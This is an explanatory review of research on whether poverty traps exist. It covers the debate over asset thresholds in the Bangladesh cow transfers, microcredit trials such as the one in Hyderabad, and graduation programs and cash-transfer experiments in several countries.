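Karlan and colleagues found two problems with the Bangladesh result, one of which concerns the price of cows. Suppose two women own nothing, and a cow costs 8,500 taka where the first lives and 10,000 where the second lives. After the transfer each has exactly one cow, but the original analysis puts the first woman below the threshold and the second above it.

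Almost half the households lived where a cow alone cost more than 9,309 taka, so they counted as above the threshold whatever else they owned. Of the 1,549 households that reported owning nothing before the transfer, 780 counted as below the threshold and 769 as above it. Local cow prices explained four times as much of the split as households' own possessions did, which is a problem for the explanation based on carts.

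Areas with expensive cows also tended to be richer, with more electricity and less land lost to river erosion. Poor households there accumulated assets faster even in the control villages, where they got no cow. When Karlan and colleagues drew separate curves for areas with cheap and expensive cows, the steep middle section disappeared from both. They concluded that location explained most of the divergence.

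The other problem is how to treat households with no productive assets. Four years after the transfer, 8.4 percent reported having none. Zero has no logarithm, so Balboni and colleagues measured assets in thousands of taka and added one before taking logs. To see how much this choice can matter, suppose five households each start with 10,000 taka, four of them grow to 15,000 and one loses everything. The table shows the average result under four methods, converted back into taka.

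| How the researcher averages | Average after four years | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| In taka, without logs | 12,000 | Growth |
| Log of (assets ÷ 10,000 + 1) | 10,800 | Growth |
| Log of (assets ÷ 1,000 + 1) | 8,200 | Decline |
| Log of (assets + 1) | 2,200 | Steep decline |

The smaller the divisor, the more a total loss lowers the average. In the real data, Karlan and colleagues found that households at every starting level gained on average when measured in taka or with the divisor of 10,000, and lost on average with no divisor. Of the five versions they compared, only the original crossed the line from below.

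The researchers then looked at seven other graduation programs, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. They did not find a threshold in any of them, or in long-running surveys of rural Bangladesh and Ghana. They do not regard their work as evidence against traps, because the transfers may have been too small to bring anyone near a threshold and the data may be too noisy to show one.

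#### The reply

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *Why do people stay poor?*, a note with the same title as the original article, concede that neither an S-shaped curve nor its position relative to the 45-degree line is reliable evidence when households differ in unobservable ways. They consider it more important whether a transfer permanently changes the path of the people it pushes past a threshold. They think the widening gap over eleven years shows that it did for at least some households.

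That gap is weaker evidence than a comparison with untreated villages would be. The control villages joined the program after the fourth year, so the eleven-year figures compare recipients above the threshold with recipients below it. When Karlan and colleagues accounted for cow prices, most of the long-run differences were no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap in total assets did not shrink, but it became very imprecise and depended heavily on three households that had acquired a lot of land.

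Balboni and colleagues also argue that they were right to use logs, because log averages describe the median household and so give less weight to a few big successes than averages in taka, which describe the mean household. Their proof assumes that the logs of productivity are spread symmetrically, and it does not cover households with zero assets. In the example above, the median household ends with 15,000 taka, far more than any of the log averages. Karlan and colleagues compared medians directly in the real data and found growth on both sides of the threshold, though it was faster above.

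The two teams also disagree about what it means when a household reports owning no assets. Balboni and colleagues assume that every household owns at least the cheapest asset that poor families nearby own, and with that assumption the curve again crosses the line from below. Karlan and colleagues instead add 100 taka to every household's assets, based on other surveys of poor Bangladeshis, and with that change the curve does not cross the line from below.

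Bandiera and colleagues point out that a trap could itself explain the difference between areas with different cow prices. If the threshold is a fixed amount of money, a more valuable cow takes more people past it, and no trap will be visible where cows are expensive. This explanation requires the expensive cows to be better or to earn more for their owners, because a higher price alone does not mean more milk.

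Balboni and colleagues report that Arunachalam and Shenoy's test rejects simple convergence in both kinds of area. Karlan and colleagues get the same result when they sort households into ten groups of equal size, but not when they use equal ranges of wealth. Alloush and Carter (2024) extended the test to populations in which only some people are trapped. According to Balboni and colleagues, Alloush and Carter applied it to the same Bangladeshi data and reached conclusions similar to those of Balboni and colleagues. This supports the original finding, but it doesn't come from an independent sample.

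It still seems true that recipients who started above 9,309 taka did better than those who started below. The evidence that those who started below were sliding back into poverty is much weaker, and a trap requires both patterns.

### Randomizing the size of the transfer

The cleanest way to test for a threshold is to give similar households assets of different value. Assaad, Osman and colleagues did this with 3,469 poor households in southern Egypt in *How Big Does a "Big Push" Need to Be?* (2026). Some households received assets worth about $700, others received half as much, and a control group received nothing.

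Over the next 40 months, assets grew slightly more in the group that got the half transfer. The larger transfer should have led to faster growth if it had taken people over a threshold that the smaller one left them below. Assaad and colleagues also checked each tenth of the starting wealth distribution and found no sign of a trap in any of them.

They also made the kind of comparison that earlier researchers had relied on. Among households that received the same transfer, it tended to raise growth more for those that were richer to begin with, which by itself would have suggested a trap. But households randomly given larger transfers showed no such advantage over those given smaller ones. This is direct evidence that comparing richer and poorer recipients can be misleading, although it does not prove that this comparison misled researchers in Bangladesh.

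The experiment did not test for a threshold at the price of a cow, which would have been out of reach for both groups. A cow cost about five times as much as the half transfer, so even the full transfer bought less than half a cow, and most recipients chose sheep or goats. The half-transfer group also received less cash support and fewer home visits, so the two groups differed in more than their assets.

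### How many households are trapped?

A single program cannot show how common traps are, but *Traps and Transfers* (Jee 2025) combines data from 27 randomized trials of cash and asset transfers, covering nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries. It finds signs of a trap in 60 percent of the trials, but estimates that on average only about 25 percent of the households in a trial were trapped.

In *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, Jee calculated the growth in a household's assets as what it produces, minus what it consumes and what wears out. He used the random transfers to estimate how much households produce at each level of assets, and their income histories to separate ability from luck. Someone who earns well year after year, not just once, is probably able rather than lucky. He then estimated how much each type of household would consume and simulated what assets it would end up with from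 different starting levels.

According to Bandiera and colleagues, 59 percent of the households owned less than the estimated threshold for their area. Only 25 percent of the households were trapped. The 59 percent figure is a different statistic from the 60 percent of trials.

The other 34 were productive enough to climb out on their own, too unproductive for even a large grant to help for long, or close enough to the threshold to save up for the cow or sewing machine they needed.

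The thresholds Jee estimated are close to the prices of things people buy. The average was $547 in Bangladesh, where a cow cost $488, and $974 in a Kenyan trial, where a metal roof cost $774. Households just above the threshold were 42 percent more likely to own a cow than those just below, while ownership of chickens, which are cheap and easy to buy one at a time, hardly differed.

The 25 percent figure is near the top of the 10 to 26 percent range he got from different versions of the analysis. It also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. One is that a more able household produces proportionally more at every level of wealth, which he admits is less plausible in cities, where people can choose among many kinds of work. Most trials also surveyed people only a few times, which makes it hard to tell ability from luck. Assaad and colleagues object that his method still compares households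 with different amounts of wealth, the kind of comparison that would have misled them in Egypt.

In Jee's simulations, the best policy gave the most to the poorest households in more than 95 percent of cases, because extra money was worth much more to them. The results therefore do not imply that governments should concentrate on people just below the threshold, who need the least help to cross it.

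### Simple economies and complicated ones

In their 2026 review, Bandiera and colleagues conclude that poverty traps exist in some places, typically simple rural economies where owning one kind of asset separates the rich from the poor. They call the evidence from more economically advanced settings inconclusive. The review's conclusion is narrower than the Bangladesh study's claim about why people stay poor, although three of the review's four authors worked on both.

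One possible reason for the difference is that traps are rarer in more complicated economies. A threshold holds someone back only if no smaller investment earns enough to build up to the larger one. In the Bangladeshi villages, a chicken cost about 100 taka and a goat about 1,000. If goats earned nearly as much as cows for each taka invested, a family could start with one goat and build up to a cow. Karlan and colleagues know of no research that measures the returns on everything poor people in a particular place could invest in, so for most places nobody knows whether people could build up this way.

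The other possibility is that traps are just as common in complicated economies but harder to see. When everyone herds cattle, researchers can count animals and look for one threshold. But driving a taxi, running a shop and training as a nurse may each have a different threshold and take a different number of years to pay off, so an average across all occupations could look smooth even if many people were stuck.

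## Does microcredit let people escape?

If people stay poor because they can't borrow, loans should end the trap. A household that a loan lifts above the threshold should keep getting richer after the lending stops.

Microcredit means small loans to people whom banks usually turn away. It spread from Bangladesh in the 1980s to more than 100 countries, and Muhammad Yunus and his Grameen Bank won the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize for it. CGAP, a financial-inclusion group housed at the World Bank, recounts in *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (2026) that the early evidence looked dramatic but mostly compared borrowers with people who had not borrowed. The two groups might have differed even without the loans.

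### The standard contract

Poor borrowers have little to pledge as collateral, so microcredit lenders typically put them in groups whose members are liable for one another's debts. The members then do much of the monitoring that makes loans expensive in the Galor-Zeira model. The first loan is small, weekly repayments start almost immediately, and people who repay on time can borrow more.

These rules protect the lender but limit what a loan can pay for. Suppose a woman borrows 10,000 rupees and repays 11,250 in fifty weekly installments of 225. If she buys vegetables to resell, she can pay the first installment from the first week's sales. If she buys a young cow that will give no milk for a year, she has to repay the whole 11,250 from other income. Her group would also prefer the vegetables, because its members would have to cover her payments if the cow died but would get none of the milk.

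The loan may also be too small. If a workshop costs 30,000 and she has 5,000, borrowing 10,000 still leaves her without a workshop.

### What the trials found

A 2015 journal issue included six randomized trials of microcredit. The table adds a seventh, from the Philippines, published in 2011.

| Country | Yearly interest rate | Loan size, as a share of average national income | Length of study |
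|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 22% | 9% | 14 months |
| Ethiopia | 12% | 118% | 36 months |
| India | 24% | 22% | 40 months |
| Mexico | 100% | 6% | 16 months |
| Mongolia | 24% | 36% | 19 months |
| Morocco | 13.5% | 21% | 24 months |
| Philippines | 63% | 24% | 36 months |

In Bosnia and the Philippines, lenders randomly chose which borderline applicants received loans. In the other five countries, researchers randomly chose the communities where lending would expand. Many people in those communities did not want a loan. In the Indian city of Hyderabad, fewer than a third of households in the chosen neighborhoods had a microloan two years later.

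The overview of the six trials found no clear evidence that microcredit reduced poverty or substantially improved living standards. But each trial alone gave imprecise estimates, so Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, pooled data from seven trials.

The method assumes that each place has its own true effect and that these effects cluster around a common average. It then pulls each trial's estimate towards that average, and pulls harder when the estimate is noisy. The weight on the common average is

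ω = se² / (σ² + se²),

where se is the trial's standard error and σ measures how much true effects vary between places. For example, if a trial finds a gain of $20 with a standard error of 10, σ is also 10 and the common average is $7, then ω is one half and the adjusted estimate is $13.50.

Meager estimated that access to microcredit raised household business profit by about $7 every two weeks at purchasing power parity, compared with an average profit of $95 in the control groups. The 95 percent interval ran from a decrease of $3 to an increase of $24.50. The estimated increase in consumption was about $3, and its interval also included zero. Around 60 percent of the apparent variation in results between the trials was sampling noise.

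These averages include people who gained access to credit but never borrowed, so the gains among borrowers could be larger. But this is probably not the main reason the effects are small, because the Bosnian and Philippine trials did not reliably find bigger effects even though more than 80 percent of their chosen applicants took a loan.

### Why the average hides the winners

The evidence suggests that an average gain of $7 is closer to one household in twenty earning $140 more and the rest nothing than to every household earning $7 more. In *Aggregating Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022), Meager compared the whole range of profits with and without access to credit and found no difference from the 5th percentile to the 75th. Above that, the estimated gains were large but very uncertain, because they depended on a few highly profitable businesses.

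BITSS's *A Meta Analysis of Distributional Treatment Effects in the Microcredit Literature*, a summary of the same project, reports that most of the effect at the extremes came from households that already had a business. For households without an existing business, the 2019 analysis estimated an effect on profit of almost exactly zero in every country where the comparison was possible.

This pattern could be because business owners were closer to a threshold, or simply because they were better at business. Most of the trials ended too early to show whether the gains would last, but researchers in Hyderabad went back after six years.

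### Hyderabad after the lenders left

For *Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (2019), Banerjee, Breza and colleagues returned to 103 of the 104 neighborhoods in the city's trial. The original researchers had paired similar neighborhoods and randomly chosen one from each pair. The lender Spandana began moving into the 52 chosen neighborhoods in early 2006 and into the others in mid-2008. In October 2010 the state government abruptly barred microlenders from making new loans or approaching borrowers for repayment, and almost all borrowers defaulted.

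When the researchers surveyed 5,744 households in 2012, nobody still had access to microcredit. One group had been able to get it for about four years and the other for about two. If loans only speed up growth that would have happened anyway, the first group's head start should have faded.

About 30 percent of households already ran a business before microcredit arrived. The researchers call them "gung-ho entrepreneurs". In the neighborhoods that got credit first, their businesses had 35 percent more assets and earned 28 percent more profit than those of similar households elsewhere. The extra profit was about 1,270 rupees a month, roughly a tenth of what an average control household spent. Revenue about doubled, but this estimate uses logs after adding one rupee, so it is sensitive to how many households reported no revenue.

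Other households had no significant gain in business assets, revenue or profit. Even among the gung-ho entrepreneurs, average total consumption did not rise significantly, although they spent more on durable goods.

The profit gain is surprisingly large given how little borrowing differed. Two years into the trial, business owners in the first neighborhoods were only 11 percentage points more likely to have taken a microloan than those in the control areas. If the whole gain had gone to those extra borrowers, each would have earned nearly 12,000 rupees more a month, over twice the average profit of business owners in the control areas. Some of the gain must therefore have reached people who would have borrowed anyway but got credit earlier or in larger amounts, or spread through the neighborhood in other ways.

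### How a threshold could produce this

Banerjee and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing two ways of running a business. One is cheap to start, like selling vegetables from home, but extra money soon stops raising its earnings. The other has a fixed cost, such as renting a shop or buying a machine, but its earnings keep rising as it grows.

They estimate the fixed cost at 7,900 rupees. Each rupee invested beyond that brings in one rupee of revenue over the year, and 60 percent of the capital is left at the end. Borrowers can get 12,000 rupees at 25 percent interest. The table shows what three business owners would have after a year under these estimates, before living expenses.

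| Own wealth | Stay small and save the rest | Expand without a loan | Borrow 12,000 and expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,340 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| 8,000 | 8,340 | 4,900 | 9,100 |
| 15,000 | 15,340 | 16,100 | 20,300 |

The loan changes the best choice only for the owner with 8,000. The poorest would lose money by borrowing to expand, and the richest would expand without it. In the researchers' simulation, 33 percent of gung-ho households were too poor for the loan to help, 37 percent were close enough for the loan to lift them out of the trap, and 30 percent had already escaped. The middle group accounted for 73 percent of the growth in business capital.

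These numbers are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the fixed cost runs from 100 to 14,400 rupees, and at the low end there would be hardly any threshold. The researchers also had to infer most households' starting wealth from how much they invested. To keep the model simple, they assumed that households could not borrow without microcredit, although control households had informal loans averaging about 41,000 rupees two years into the trial.

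### Or are business owners just more able?

Banerjee and colleagues agree that existing owners were more able or more motivated. To check that the difference wasn't just due to time in business, they compared businesses that started at the same time, some just before the lender Spandana reached their area and some just after. They could do this because Spandana opened its branches over thirteen months. Access to credit raised an index of business results by 0.15 standard deviations for businesses that opened before the lender arrived. Those that opened after did 0.18 standard deviations worse than their counterparts in control areas, though this estimate could be due to chance. Easy credit seems to have drawn in people with less talent for business.

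Wealth mattered too. When the researchers reweighted the gung-ho households to be as poor as the others, their advantage in business capital fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Reweighting the other households to be as rich as the gung-ho ones did not make credit work better for them. The researchers had the necessary data for only about 480 households, so both results are rough.

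Ability alone does not explain why the gap lasted. If talented owners earned less on each additional rupee, those who got credit two years later should have caught up. But a talented owner whose returns never diminished could keep a head start without any threshold. To rule this out, the researchers looked at borrowing from relatives, moneylenders and suppliers. If expansion had always been profitable, owners would already have borrowed all they could from these sources, and microcredit would not have led them to borrow more. Instead, after six years, the gung-ho households that got microcredit first had about 12,000 rupees more in business loans from other sources than those that got it later. One would expect this if a partial sum had been useless to them until the microloan brought the full amount within reach.

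Another possible reason is that suppliers may offer more credit to a shop that has grown, because it is a safer customer. The model excludes this by giving everyone the same borrowing limit.

The mass default is also hard to reconcile with the threshold explanation. Borrowers who had just taken out a new loan when repayments stopped kept about 8,000 rupees more than those who had nearly finished paying. By the researchers' own estimates, that should have been enough to move some owners over the threshold, but two years later their businesses were doing no better. The researchers use this comparison to show that the windfall did not cause their main result.

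It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. Meager found that credit helped existing business owners a lot in some countries, made little difference in others, and in some may have reduced their profits.

### Better contracts

If the standard contract funds too little and demands repayment too soon, changing it should help. In Kolkata, Field and colleagues tested later repayment by giving some borrowers two months before their first payment. These borrowers invested more and later earned higher profits, but they also defaulted more often. Lenders therefore have a reason to keep early installments, even if these discourage good investments. VoxDev's *Microfinance*, a review of the research, also reports that the timing and flexibility of repayments affect both business results and default.

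In Pakistan, Bari and colleagues let borrowers with a good record acquire a business asset worth four times their old loan limit. Under a form of hire purchase, the lender bought the asset and the borrower paid for it gradually. These borrowers had larger businesses, higher profits and higher household consumption than borrowers who could get only an ordinary-sized loan. Banerjee and colleagues see this as further evidence that some investments have to be made in one large step. The contract also eases the collateral problem, because the lender can take the asset back.

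Larger loans do not help everyone. When Bryan, Karlan and Osman tested them with a lender in Egypt, the average effect was small. Borrowers predicted to do best with the larger loans earned much more, while profits fell among those predicted to do worst.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Microfinance Can Raise Incomes* (Cai, Park and Wang, 2025), which studied a government program of village loan funds in rural China. According to the Financial Access Initiative's *The Please Don't Unsubscribe Edition*, average household income was 32 percent higher in villages with a fund. Income from self-employment rose by 59 percent and wage income by 41 percent, mostly because people migrated for work. Cai and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The loans were larger and cheaper than usual, and borrowers repaid them in one lump sum. Villagers previously had little access to formal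 credit, and off-farm jobs paid well. The trial does not show which of these mattered. The rise in income also does not show that villagers had been in a trap, since it could disappear if the funds closed.

### Who is too poor to borrow?

CGAP reviewed 405 studies of credit published between 1994 and 2025 and found that gains were concentrated among people who had run a business before, controlled the money themselves and had something profitable to invest in. The people most at risk of harm were very poor households that borrowed repeatedly to pay for everyday needs, first-time entrepreneurs who took large loans without other support, and people whose repayments stayed fixed when their income fell. Meager found little sign of such harm in the seven trials, but those measured ordinary expansions of credit, not a lending boom like the one that ended in crisis in Andhra Pradesh, which then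 included Hyderabad.

A loan is therefore most useful to someone who can almost afford a good investment and is able to run it. Someone much further below the threshold would still fall short after borrowing, and would also be in debt. CGAP wants lenders to check that each client has an opportunity that will earn more than the loan costs. Banerjee and colleagues also favor more selective lending, partly because growing businesses hire people. In Hyderabad, gung-ho households that got credit first paid about 590 rupees more a month in wages. But if lenders followed this advice, the poorest households would mostly have to wait for someone else to hire them.

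## Do grants of cash or assets lift people out for good?

Grants can help people who are too poor to borrow. Researchers can also use them to test whether a poverty trap exists. If it does, a one-off grant large enough to lift a family over the threshold should have effects that last or grow, while the effects of a smaller grant should fade.

Trials in poor countries have found gains that lasted for years, and in one Indian program the gains grew for seven years. It is harder to tell whether the recipients had been in a poverty trap. In rich countries, recent trials have mostly found that cash helps while payments continue.

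### How to read a gap

Researchers usually measure the gap between recipients and a randomly chosen comparison group. That gap can close because recipients fall back or because the comparison group catches up.

| Situation | Recipients | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, and the grant is large enough | Climb | Stay poor | Grows, then lasts |
| Trap, but the grant is too small | Fall back | Stay poor | Closes |
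| Single low steady state | Fall back | Stay poor | Closes |
| Slow escape | Climb | Climb | Closes slowly |

The effect of a grant may therefore fade either because there is no threshold or because the grant was too small to lift recipients past it. Only a trial with larger grants could show which explanation is right. Balboni and colleagues note that very similar programs can have very different effects, depending on how many households they push past the threshold.

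A grant can also have a lasting effect where there is no trap. In the earlier example of slow escape, recipients of the 350 grant are still about 210 ahead after ten years. But that gap shrinks from the start, so a growing gap is better evidence of a trap than one that merely persists.

### Goats, guinea pigs and weekly visits

The broadest test of graduation programs covered Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. In *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (2015), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues followed 10,495 of the poorest households in selected villages and randomly assigned about half of them to the program. Those households received an asset worth between $437 and $1,228 at purchasing power parity, enough to buy four to eight goats in most countries. Many chose goats, though most households in Peru chose guinea pigs. They also received training,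 regular visits for about two years and, in most places, a temporary allowance so they would not have to sell or eat the animals.

When the program ended, consumption per person was $4.55 a month higher than in the comparison group, or roughly 5 percent. A year later, three years after the households got their assets, the gain had not shrunk. Income was higher in all six countries, and consumption was higher in all but Honduras, but early improvements in physical health and women's empowerment had faded.

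The program cost about as much per household as a household consumed in a year. An extra 5 percent of consumption each year would take about twenty years to add up to that cost, even without discounting, so the case for the program depended heavily on how long the gains would last. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs in five of the six countries, but they had only three years of data.

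The Ethiopian program was unusual in requiring households to deposit savings equal to the full value of their animals, about $1,228, before they could withdraw any of the money. It did so because the government prohibited unconditional gifts to the poor. All but 15 of 458 households managed it within the program. So very poor people could save a large sum once they had an asset and a food-for-work program to rely on. A test for a poverty trap would need to show whether they could have saved it without the asset.

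Bandiera and colleagues cite a graduation program in northern Kenya in which people in good mental health made lasting gains, while those with severe symptoms of depression gained little. A grant may make up for a lack of capital but not for an illness that makes the capital hard to use.

### Ten years in West Bengal

Researchers followed the Indian households from the six-country trial for a decade. *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program* (Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma, 2020) compares households that the organization Bandhan had offered a place in the program with similar households in the same hamlets. Both groups initially consumed about $1.35 per person per day. The table gives later averages in 2018 dollars at purchasing power parity.

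| Time since the transfer | Daily consumption per person, comparison group | Daily consumption per person, program group | Monthly household income, comparison group | Monthly household income, program group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $1.80 | $2.00 | $144 | $170 |
| 3 years | $2.20 | $2.50 | $271 | $313 |
| 7 years | $2.40 | $3.10 | $412 | $617 |
| 10 years | $2.90 | $3.53 | $497 | $680 |

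The gap in income grew from $26 a month to $205 and was still $183 after ten years. These averages include everyone offered the program, although only 266 of 514 households accepted. Some villagers believed that Bandhan was a Christian organization trying to convert them, and some women feared that their husbands would mishandle the animals. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, participants gained about twice as much as the table shows.

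The recipients' results are close to what a trap would predict, but the comparison households did not stay poor. Their consumption more than doubled, and the share in which everyone had enough to eat rose from 10 to 70 percent. Banerjee and colleagues say their results fit either an escape from a trap or lasting gains without one. After ten years, even the program group was only just above the World Bank's line for moderate poverty, and it would take a longer study to show that it had settled at a higher level.

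How recipients got richer also differs from the simplest models. At first they earned more from animals, and by the third year from small businesses as well. By the seventh year they also earned more in wages, mostly because family members had migrated for work. By the tenth, their lead in business income had narrowed, while their lead in money sent home by migrants had more than doubled. Their lead in assets had fallen by more than half since the seventh year.

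In Banerjee and Newman's model, people without capital do wage work, but in West Bengal, getting good wage work seems to have required some capital. Migrants from program families were less likely to go to Kolkata, the nearest big city, and more likely to go to cities further away, and they stayed longer. The extra wealth may have paid for the journey, or the program may have made people better informed or more confident. Either way, the grant seems to have helped families benefit from India's growth, which was also raising incomes in the comparison group.

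### Uganda's grants for young people

A Ugandan program had a different result. The government invited groups of young adults to propose how they would learn a trade and buy tools, then chose among eligible groups by lottery. The grants were about $375 a person, and nobody supervised the spending. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez found that after four years, members of the winning groups earned 38 percent more than members of the losing groups and were more likely to practice a skilled trade.

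By the ninth year, the winners' gain in earnings had largely disappeared. The others had caught up by finding paid work, according to Banerjee and colleagues' summary of the research, and the winners had not slid back into poverty. It looks as if people were slowly escaping poverty anyway, and the grant gave the winners a head start of several years. But the applicants had formed groups and written proposals, so they may have been better able to escape than poorer or less organized people.

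When the researchers returned after twelve years, during the Covid-19 pandemic, some differences had reappeared. According to GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026), men who had won grants earned 22 percent more than men who had not, had about $35 more in savings, and were better able to keep their jobs. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, infers that a grant can protect a family in a crisis even after its effect on ordinary income has gone. That is plausible, since a trade and a set of tools are useful when other jobs disappear, but the evidence covers only men and one crisis.

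### Why a poor person might gamble

Another experiment in Uganda tested for thresholds by observing how people took risks. According to Bandiera and colleagues, Kaboski and co-authors offered people a choice between a safer lottery with a small prize and a riskier one with a large prize. The riskier lottery paid less on average, but 27 percent of participants chose it.

Choosing a riskier lottery with a lower expected payoff could be sensible for someone who needs to make an investment that can't be split into smaller ones. Suppose a sewing machine costs 100 and will be worth 200 to its owner over its lifetime. The safer lottery pays 40 half the time, for an expected payoff of 20. The riskier one pays 90 a fifth of the time, for an expected payoff of 18.

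A woman with 20 cannot afford the machine even if she wins the safer lottery, which leaves her with 40 on average. If she wins the riskier lottery, she has 110, buys the machine and keeps 10, so that lottery is worth 58 to her on average. A woman with 70 should choose the safer lottery, because its prize of 40 is enough for her to buy the machine. A woman with 5 should also choose it, because even the riskier lottery's prize of 90 would leave her short. The riskier lottery therefore makes sense only for people who are a certain amount short of the machine's price.

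Some of the 27 percent may have enjoyed taking risks. But winners of the large prize made indivisible investments that winners of smaller prizes could not afford. The result suggests that some people want large sums more than the average value of the money would imply, but it does not show that they would have stayed poor without one.

### What happens to the neighbors?

A grant could help its recipients but harm their neighbors, for example if the recipients' spending raised the price of food. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the grant's benefit.

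This problem complicated the results of GiveDirectly's first trial in Kenya. In *Household Response to Income Changes* (2013), Haushofer and Shapiro studied poor rural households randomly chosen to receive at least $404. Three years after the program began, recipients had about 40 percent more assets than households in distant villages, but they did not clearly consume more. They did better on several measures than neighbors in their own villages who had received nothing.

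Suppose that recipients spend 100 a month, their neighbors 90, and households in distant villages 100. Comparing recipients with their neighbors shows a gain of 10. Comparing both groups with distant villages shows no gain for recipients and a loss of 10 for their neighbors. Berk Özler of the World Bank questioned whether the transfers had lasting benefits, which began an argument that the Center for Global Development (2018) describes. GiveDirectly considered the same results encouraging. Neither comparison was perfect, because the transfers may have affected neighbors and distant villages may have differed for other reasons.

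A much larger trial provided clearer evidence of how transfers affect neighbors. In *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2019) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 households in an area of 653 Kenyan villages. The payments equaled over 15 percent of local output in the places that received them. Households that received nothing also gained, as did local firms, and prices rose very little. In the published version, Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local output by $2.50.

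Output can rise this much with little inflation if people and businesses have time to spare. A shopkeeper who spends half the day waiting for customers can serve twice as many without charging more. But the extra demand should fade once recipients have spent the money, unless they or their neighbors have invested some of it.

Some of the effects seem to have lasted. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution*, report early signs that areas that received more cash still had more or larger businesses five to seven years later. GiveDirectly's early estimate is that recipients were spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later, and it says their neighbors were also still spending more. The charity expects ten-year results by mid-2027.

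GiveDirectly is now trying something similar in Malawi, on a larger scale. According to *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026), it is paying as many as 230,000 adults about $700 each, roughly a year's output per person. The money reached the village of Kamala in February 2026. Residents have since bought electric sewing machines and the area's first refrigerator, and someone has opened a makeshift cinema with 12-cent tickets. These are the kinds of indivisible investments that poverty-trap models describe, but half a year is too short to tell whether they will raise incomes for good.

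### All at once or every month?

If escaping poverty requires crossing a threshold, the timing of payments should matter. In *Universal Basic Income*, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) tested this in 295 Kenyan villages. GiveDirectly offered money to every adult in the villages chosen for payments.

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | About $23 a month for twelve years |
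| Short-term | 80 | About $23 a month for two years |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two installments two months apart |
| Comparison | 100 | Nothing |

The researchers surveyed the villages around the end of 2019, when all three paid groups had received about the same amount. The long-term group expected another ten years of payments, the short-term group expected only a few more payments, and the lump-sum group expected no more.

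The long-term payments increased the number of non-farm businesses by 25 percent and nearly doubled those businesses' earnings before the cost of family labor. People did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses, without working less overall. Workers from outside the villages seem to have filled the vacated farm jobs, and wages rose.

The lump sum and the long-term payments had similar effects on business. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients did best of all, but their lead over the long-term group was small enough to be due to chance. The short-term payments clearly increased the number of businesses and their sales less than the lump sum did, even though both groups had received about the same amount of money.

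Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of an indivisible investment. Suppose opening a shop costs $400. Someone with a lump sum of $500 can open it at once. Someone who receives $23 a month would have to save every payment for about a year and a half. If the payments last two years, she would then have only a few months of extra income left to put into the shop, so she may decide that saving is not worth it. If they last twelve years, she has much more reason to save.

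The researchers found support for this in people's use of savings clubs. Members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot, which turns small payments into a large one. People in the long-term group were far more likely to join a club than those in the other two groups. In an earlier GiveDirectly program, most people who could choose between a lump sum and installments chose the lump sum.

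The lump sum also costs less than a sixth as much as twelve years of payments, which add up to nearly $3,300 per adult. But the monthly payments improved mental health more, perhaps because people who had put their lump sum into a business had nothing to fall back on. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that all three kinds of payment reduced hunger during the pandemic, and that the effects of the long-term payments lasted longest. None fully made up for lost income.

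None of these results shows that anyone has permanently escaped poverty. The two-year payments were still arriving during the main survey, and the long-term payments, which began in 2018, will run until 2030. Land prices also make the gains harder to judge. The value of households' land rose by more than the cash they had received, although they had bought no more land. Some of the increase came from new buildings and other improvements, but some may have come from people now thinking the villages were better places to live.

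### Do bigger grants do disproportionately more?

If everyone faced the same threshold, a grant just large enough to cross it would do far more than one slightly smaller. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in 115 studies of 72 programs in low- and middle-income countries and found that the effects rose roughly in proportion to the size of the grant.

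They call this a weak test, because the threshold for escape may differ between families. Suppose a hundred families need 200 to escape, another hundred need 400, another hundred need 600 and the last hundred need 800. A grant of 200 to every family frees one hundred of them, a grant of 400 frees two hundred, and so on. The number who escape rises in a straight line with the size of the grant, even though every family started out trapped.

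Crosta and colleagues found that after two years the effects of completed programs on consumption had faded modestly and those on assets had not faded, though few studies went beyond four years. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Kondylis and Loeser, which found that the effects of larger transfers faded faster than those of smaller ones, whereas a poverty trap would tend to make them fade more slowly.

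Whether a grant counts as large depends on the obstacle. In a Bangladeshi experiment that Bandiera and colleagues describe, researchers offered rural households roughly the price of a bus ticket to look for work elsewhere during the lean season. Many went, most of them did well, and they were more likely to go again in later years without being paid. The fare was small, but a failed trip could have been disastrous for the poorest families, and the grant let them find out whether the trip would pay.

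### Cash in rich countries

Proposals to share the gains from AI mostly concern countries where few people need basic assets such as a cow or a metal roof. In the US, more than 250 guaranteed-income pilots have run across 40 states and the District of Columbia in the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). These programs give people regular cash with no restrictions on how they spend it. Because the payments usually stop after a few years, the pilots are better suited to measuring relief from poverty than permanent escape from it.

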